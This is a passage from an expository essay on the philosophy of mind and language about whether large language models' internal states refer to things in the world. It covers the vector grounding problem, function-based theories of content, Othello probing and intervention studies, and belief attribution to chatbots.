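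New names are harder to explain. Suppose the farmer asks a chatbot to design and name a gate latch that cows can't nudge open. It describes a latch, calls it the Nudgelock, and later warns her that the Nudgelock's spring may rust. Nobody had used this name for this latch before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. It would be natural to say that the chatbot intended the name for the latch it had described and believed that the spring might rust.

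A bibliotechnist could reply that human texts contain many passages where someone describes a thing and then names it. The model reproduces this pattern, and the new name gets its reference from the description, whose words do come from people. Harnad thought that "zebra" could get its meaning from "horse" and "stripes" in the same way. This reply seems fair in the case of the latch. But Lederman and Mahowald think that such replies complicate bibliotechnism until there is little reason to prefer it. They also think that the hypothesis that models have beliefs and desires explains their behaviour more simply.

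Their case also depends on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known version. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that new names are evidence of beliefs for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence. Someone who thinks a belief needs a certain kind of history will want to know how the model's internal states came about.

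### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (first circulated in 2023, peer-reviewed version published in February 2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask Harnad's question about vectors instead of symbols. A model changes its vectors only according to their numerical values, so it isn't obvious how a vector could be about cows except to the people who interpret it.

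"Grounding" can mean connecting a word with a thing in the world, with sights and movements stored in the same system, with other words, with what a partner in conversation takes it to mean, or with entries in a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only the first, which they call referential grounding, can solve the problem, because the others connect one representation with another or assume that something already has content. They reject Harnad's own proposal for this reason, since it connects the word "horse" with stored shapes. This is a little unfair to Harnad, because his detectors respond to real horses and improve through feedback, and Coelho Mollo and Millière go on to require something quite similar.

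They borrow two conditions from theories like Dretske's and Millikan's. For a state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information.

The information comes through people who have seen the cows they write about, and the way they write reflects how things are. For example, "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists events in the order they happened, and words for similar colours tend to occur near each other. A model that learns from such texts is therefore connected to the world indirectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare it to the many people who have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it. Harnad rejects the comparison because he thinks other people's descriptions can replace experience only for someone with enough experience of her own to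 understand them. Someone who has never encountered uranium has still handled metal and been ill, while a model trained on text has no such experience to draw on.

Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference, but they think it concerns how a model's states came to have content, not whether they have it. They have a point, since a boy's belief about a cow's stomach is his own even if he got it from his teacher. Harnad objects that a boy with no experience of anything couldn't have understood the teacher.

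Showing that a model's states meet the other condition is harder. Pre-training penalises bad predictions of text, so it seems to give a state only the function of helping to predict text. But engineers train a chatbot further by showing people different answers to a question and adjusting the model to favour the kind that people prefer. The usual standards are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. If a chatbot answers that a cow's stomach has two compartments, its mistake is about cows, not about which words are likely in English. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training preserves some internal states because they help the model to give accurate answers. Such a state then has the function of tracking how things are, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so. As with the frog, the state can have this function even if the model isn't right very often.

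The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that a procedure as minor as fine-tuning should make the difference between having intentionality and lacking it, since models are already impressive beforehand. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, since many simple animals have states with content and a complex system could produce impressive results without any. This is a good reply, because a theory that bases content on function has to look at what training selected for, however brief the training was.

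They also suggest, more tentatively, that pre-training may be enough in some areas. Suppose a text reports five yes-or-no facts about a farm, such as whether the gate is shut. The farm then has 2⁵ = 32 possible states. If people can express each fact in a hundred ways, they can report any one state in 100⁵, or ten billion, ways. A model that keeps track of the five facts needs far less capacity than one that memorises reports, so the pressure to predict text efficiently should favour internal states that track the facts.

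### What the training rewards

A causal theory of content gives only weak support to the claim that the states of a model that reads only text are about things in the world. Cows affect the model's "cow" vector only by leading people to write about them. For the vector to mean cow, Fodor's theory requires its other causes to depend on cows, but here the effect of cows seems to depend on the written word. If cows stopped leading people to write "cow", the written word would still activate the vector, but if writing no longer affected the model, cows wouldn't either. Fodor's theory therefore seems to make the vector about a word. The farmer's thought about cows doesn't have this problem, because she can see a cow in the lane as well as read about one.

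A theory of function does better, but it again raises the problem of whether the frog's state is about flies or small dark things. Suppose most people who rate a chatbot's answers falsely believe that cows lie down when rain is coming. They will prefer answers that repeat this belief, and training will preserve the states that produce those answers. We could say that these states have the function of tracking what cows do, and that the raters' error has made them inaccurate, or that their function is to track what raters believe, in which case they are working correctly.

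In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection. Theories of function became credible as accounts of animals that have to find food and escape predators, and a frog whose prey detector keeps misfiring goes hungry. A language model's training selects for linguistic adequacy, and Cojocariu thinks the model's connection with the world derives from that of the people who rate it.

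Whether a model's content would be original depends partly on how we understand this borrowing. If an internal state is correct just when it agrees with what raters think, its content is derived, like a thermostat's. But raters often prefer an answer because they have looked up the facts. Then the facts about cows help explain why the state survived, and the raters are more like the boy's teacher. This second description is more plausible when answers are easy to check, such as how many compartments a cow's stomach has, than when raters go by their impressions, so a single model could have states of both kinds.

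Cojocariu also holds that organisms achieve grounding before they have language. A cat tracking a mouse is in touch with the mouse, and a child is in touch with cats before she learns the word "cat". She then learns to say it when she sees one, and later to explain what a cat is. A model masters the explanations without going through the earlier stages. This fairly describes a model trained only on text. Cojocariu's further claim, that theories of grounding can produce only more descriptions and never grounding itself, is less convincing. A theory can correctly describe what grounding requires without producing it, just as a theory of digestion can for digestion.

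The structure of a model's internal states gives more direct evidence. *The Vector Grounding Problem* reports a 2022 study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who used text characters to build small grids, each containing a marker. They showed language models a few grids labelled with words such as "left" and "right", then tested them on new ones. The largest model, GPT-3, did well even when the researchers had rotated all the directions together. It could also estimate the numerical codes for new colours from a few examples, so its colour words seem to be arranged much as colours are.

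These results are hard to explain unless the model had learned something about how directions and colours relate to one another. But the structure it learned fits a rotated world as well as an ordinary one, so by itself it isn't about either. The examples in the prompt linked it to a particular grid. Similarly, a scrub jay's inner map needs more than its shape to be a map of one particular garden.

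In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi and colleagues treat a model as an interface between its users and the body of human writing, and they warn against confusing the operations it performs on symbols with the content of its output. This explains how a chatbot could be informative even if none of its internal states were about anything. It doesn't show that those states aren't about anything, because that depends on what they do.

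### An Othello board inside a network

The best-known attempt to find out used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, she turns them over and they become hers. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on transcripts, which list the moves of a game in order. They didn't give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. The legal moves depend on who holds which squares, and transcripts don't record this, because discs change hands throughout the game.

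The researchers looked for the missing information with probes. A probe is a small, separate program trained to read a feature off a network's internal activity. Suppose, to simplify, that the activity connected with one occupied square consists of two numbers, and that the probe subtracts the second from the first. A positive result means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and a negative one means it belongs to the opponent. If the activity is (2, 1), the result is 1, and the probe labels the disc "mine". If its labels match the real positions in games that weren't used to train it, the activity carries information about the board.

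However, the model might not use the pattern that a probe detects, just as a tree doesn't use the information in its rings. A complicated probe might even compute the board position itself from traces of the earlier moves.

Researchers test whether a network uses the information by changing the activity and watching what the network does next. In the illustration, they could change (2, 1) to (1, 2), so that the probe's result falls from 1 to −1 and its output becomes "yours". Neel Nanda and colleagues did something like this with the Othello model in 2023. They found patterns of activity for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and when they changed the pattern for a disc from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit a board with that disc flipped. So other parts of the network depend on the pattern to predict a move, which makes it unlike tree rings.

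Coelho Mollo and Millière take this as a case where pre-training gave a state the function of tracking something beyond the text. The case is good evidence that the model uses the information, but weaker evidence that the state is about anything outside the transcript. The list of moves determines who holds each square, and a computer can generate any number of legal games without a physical board, so it is hard to think of a case where the state would be right about the moves and wrong about the board. By contrast, what people write about cows often differs from what is true of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are special, because they have strict rules and a fixed set of pieces and positions.

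In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) traced how information about an environment affects which words a model predicts. They found that the connection between words and environment forms mainly in the middle layers and depends on attention heads, the parts of a network that gather information from elsewhere in the input. They also tested whether these heads contribute to the prediction or are merely active at the time. They found the same effect in dialogue that included images and in a state-space model, a newer kind of network, but not in an LSTM, an older kind.

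The study by Wu and colleagues goes further than the Othello study in one respect, because it locates the mechanism that links words to a scene. But they use "grounding" for a link between words and information about the surroundings, and the model receives both as input. By the standard of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, such a link may only connect one representation with another, and it doesn't explain what makes the input about a scene.

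No intervention could settle whether a state's content is original, because an intervention shows only what the state does, and originality depends on what makes the state right or wrong. If a repairman bends the strip in a thermostat and the heating comes on, this shows that the strip's position controls the heating, but the strip's content still derives from the owner's purposes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have an example that makes the difficulty even clearer. They imagine an untrained model whose settings, by an extraordinary coincidence, exactly match those of a trained one. Like Swampman, it has no history, so on their theory its states aren't about anything. Yet every probe and every intervention would give the same results in both models. If the theory is right, researchers can't tell whether a model's states have content by examining the finished model alone, because they also need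 to know how it was trained. (Even a little further training would start to give the lucky model functions of its own.)

### Whether the model believes anything

A state can be about something without being a belief. The farmer may believe that the gate is open, hope that it is, or merely imagine it, and the content is the same each time. Philosophers call believing, hoping and imagining propositional attitudes. *The Vector Grounding Problem* doesn't claim that models have these attitudes or understand anything. It compares models' internal states to cells in an animal's brain that represent the edges of objects without knowing anything about edges. In 2025 Chalmers asked whether theories of content give us grounds for attributing propositional attitudes to language models. The Othello studies wouldn't be enough to justify attributing them, since a pattern that stands for a disc might work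 as a belief about the position, as a supposition, or as one step in a calculation that involves no attitudes.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with human beings. On this view, ChatGPT knows things, wonders about things and has desires. Cappelen and Dever argue that people make sense of chatbots by crediting them with a whole range of attitudes and abilities at once, as they do with one another. They also think that philosophers built their theories of language and mind around human beings, and that we shouldn't expect a machine to meet every condition that happens to hold for people. The paper agrees that traditional views contain assumptions based on human beings.

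They are right that a theory shouldn't exclude machines just because it was designed for people. But being able to make sense of a chatbot by attributing beliefs and desires to it is weaker evidence that it has them than it would be for a stranger from another country. A model trained to continue texts by people with beliefs and desires would sound as if it had them whether or not it did, just as an actor playing a king sounds like one. The stranger had no such training. Interpretationists will answer that the actor's behaviour offstage shows he isn't a king, and that if a model's behaviour fitted the same beliefs in every situation, there would be nothing left to doubt. Experiments can test how far models meet this standard, but someone who thinks that beliefs depend on history or on conscious experience won't accept it.

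### Images, robots and tools

Many current systems take in pictures as well as text, but according to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, this alone does little to make their internal states about anything. A model such as CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, may represent only patterns in pixels and words, because nothing in its training rewards it for getting the world right. Connecting a model to a robot doesn't automatically help either. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction down into simple steps and a robot carries them out. If the robot drops a cup, nothing in the language model changes, so its states are no more about cups than they would be without the robot.

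Other robots learn differently. In a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and a series of models from the company Physical Intelligence. These models learn from images, language, and records of a robot's body position and movements. Some of their internal states persist through training because they help the system choose actions that have the right result. If a state that usually occurs when a cup is present leads the gripper to close on empty air, the state has failed, and that failure doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about cups. This is much closer to the frog's case, although people still choose the tasks and supply many of the examples.

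Similar training is possible without a body. If a model writes a program to add up the farmer's milk yields and is rewarded only when the total is right, a persuasive but faulty program gets no reward. This answers part of Cojocariu's objection, because the reward no longer depends on whether a rater believes the model's output.

A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, replied to the post by asking how any of this differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until it behaves successfully. He wrote that a human judges the success in both cases. The difference may well be one of degree, but engineers know what each setting of a controller is for. Nobody decided what the Othello model's patterns should stand for, and researchers had to discover them, so the model resembles the sleeper's robot in that respect.

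When a system combines a model with a memory, a web browser and other programs, it is also unclear whether the content belongs to the model, a component that makes plans, or the whole system over the hours it works on a task. If the system writes itself notes in English and consults them later, the notes are like Otto's notebook. Their words have derived content, whatever we conclude about the states that guide the system when it reads them.

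Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if models have content, it may be partly or wholly alien to us. Training could favour a state that tracks a feature of the world people have no word for, because tracking it helps the model predict text or earn rewards. The patterns that Nanda and colleagues found sort Othello discs into the current player's and the opponent's, whereas a person would naturally describe them as black and white. People can easily understand that distinction once they think of it, but researchers can't train a probe to look for a feature that has never occurred to them.
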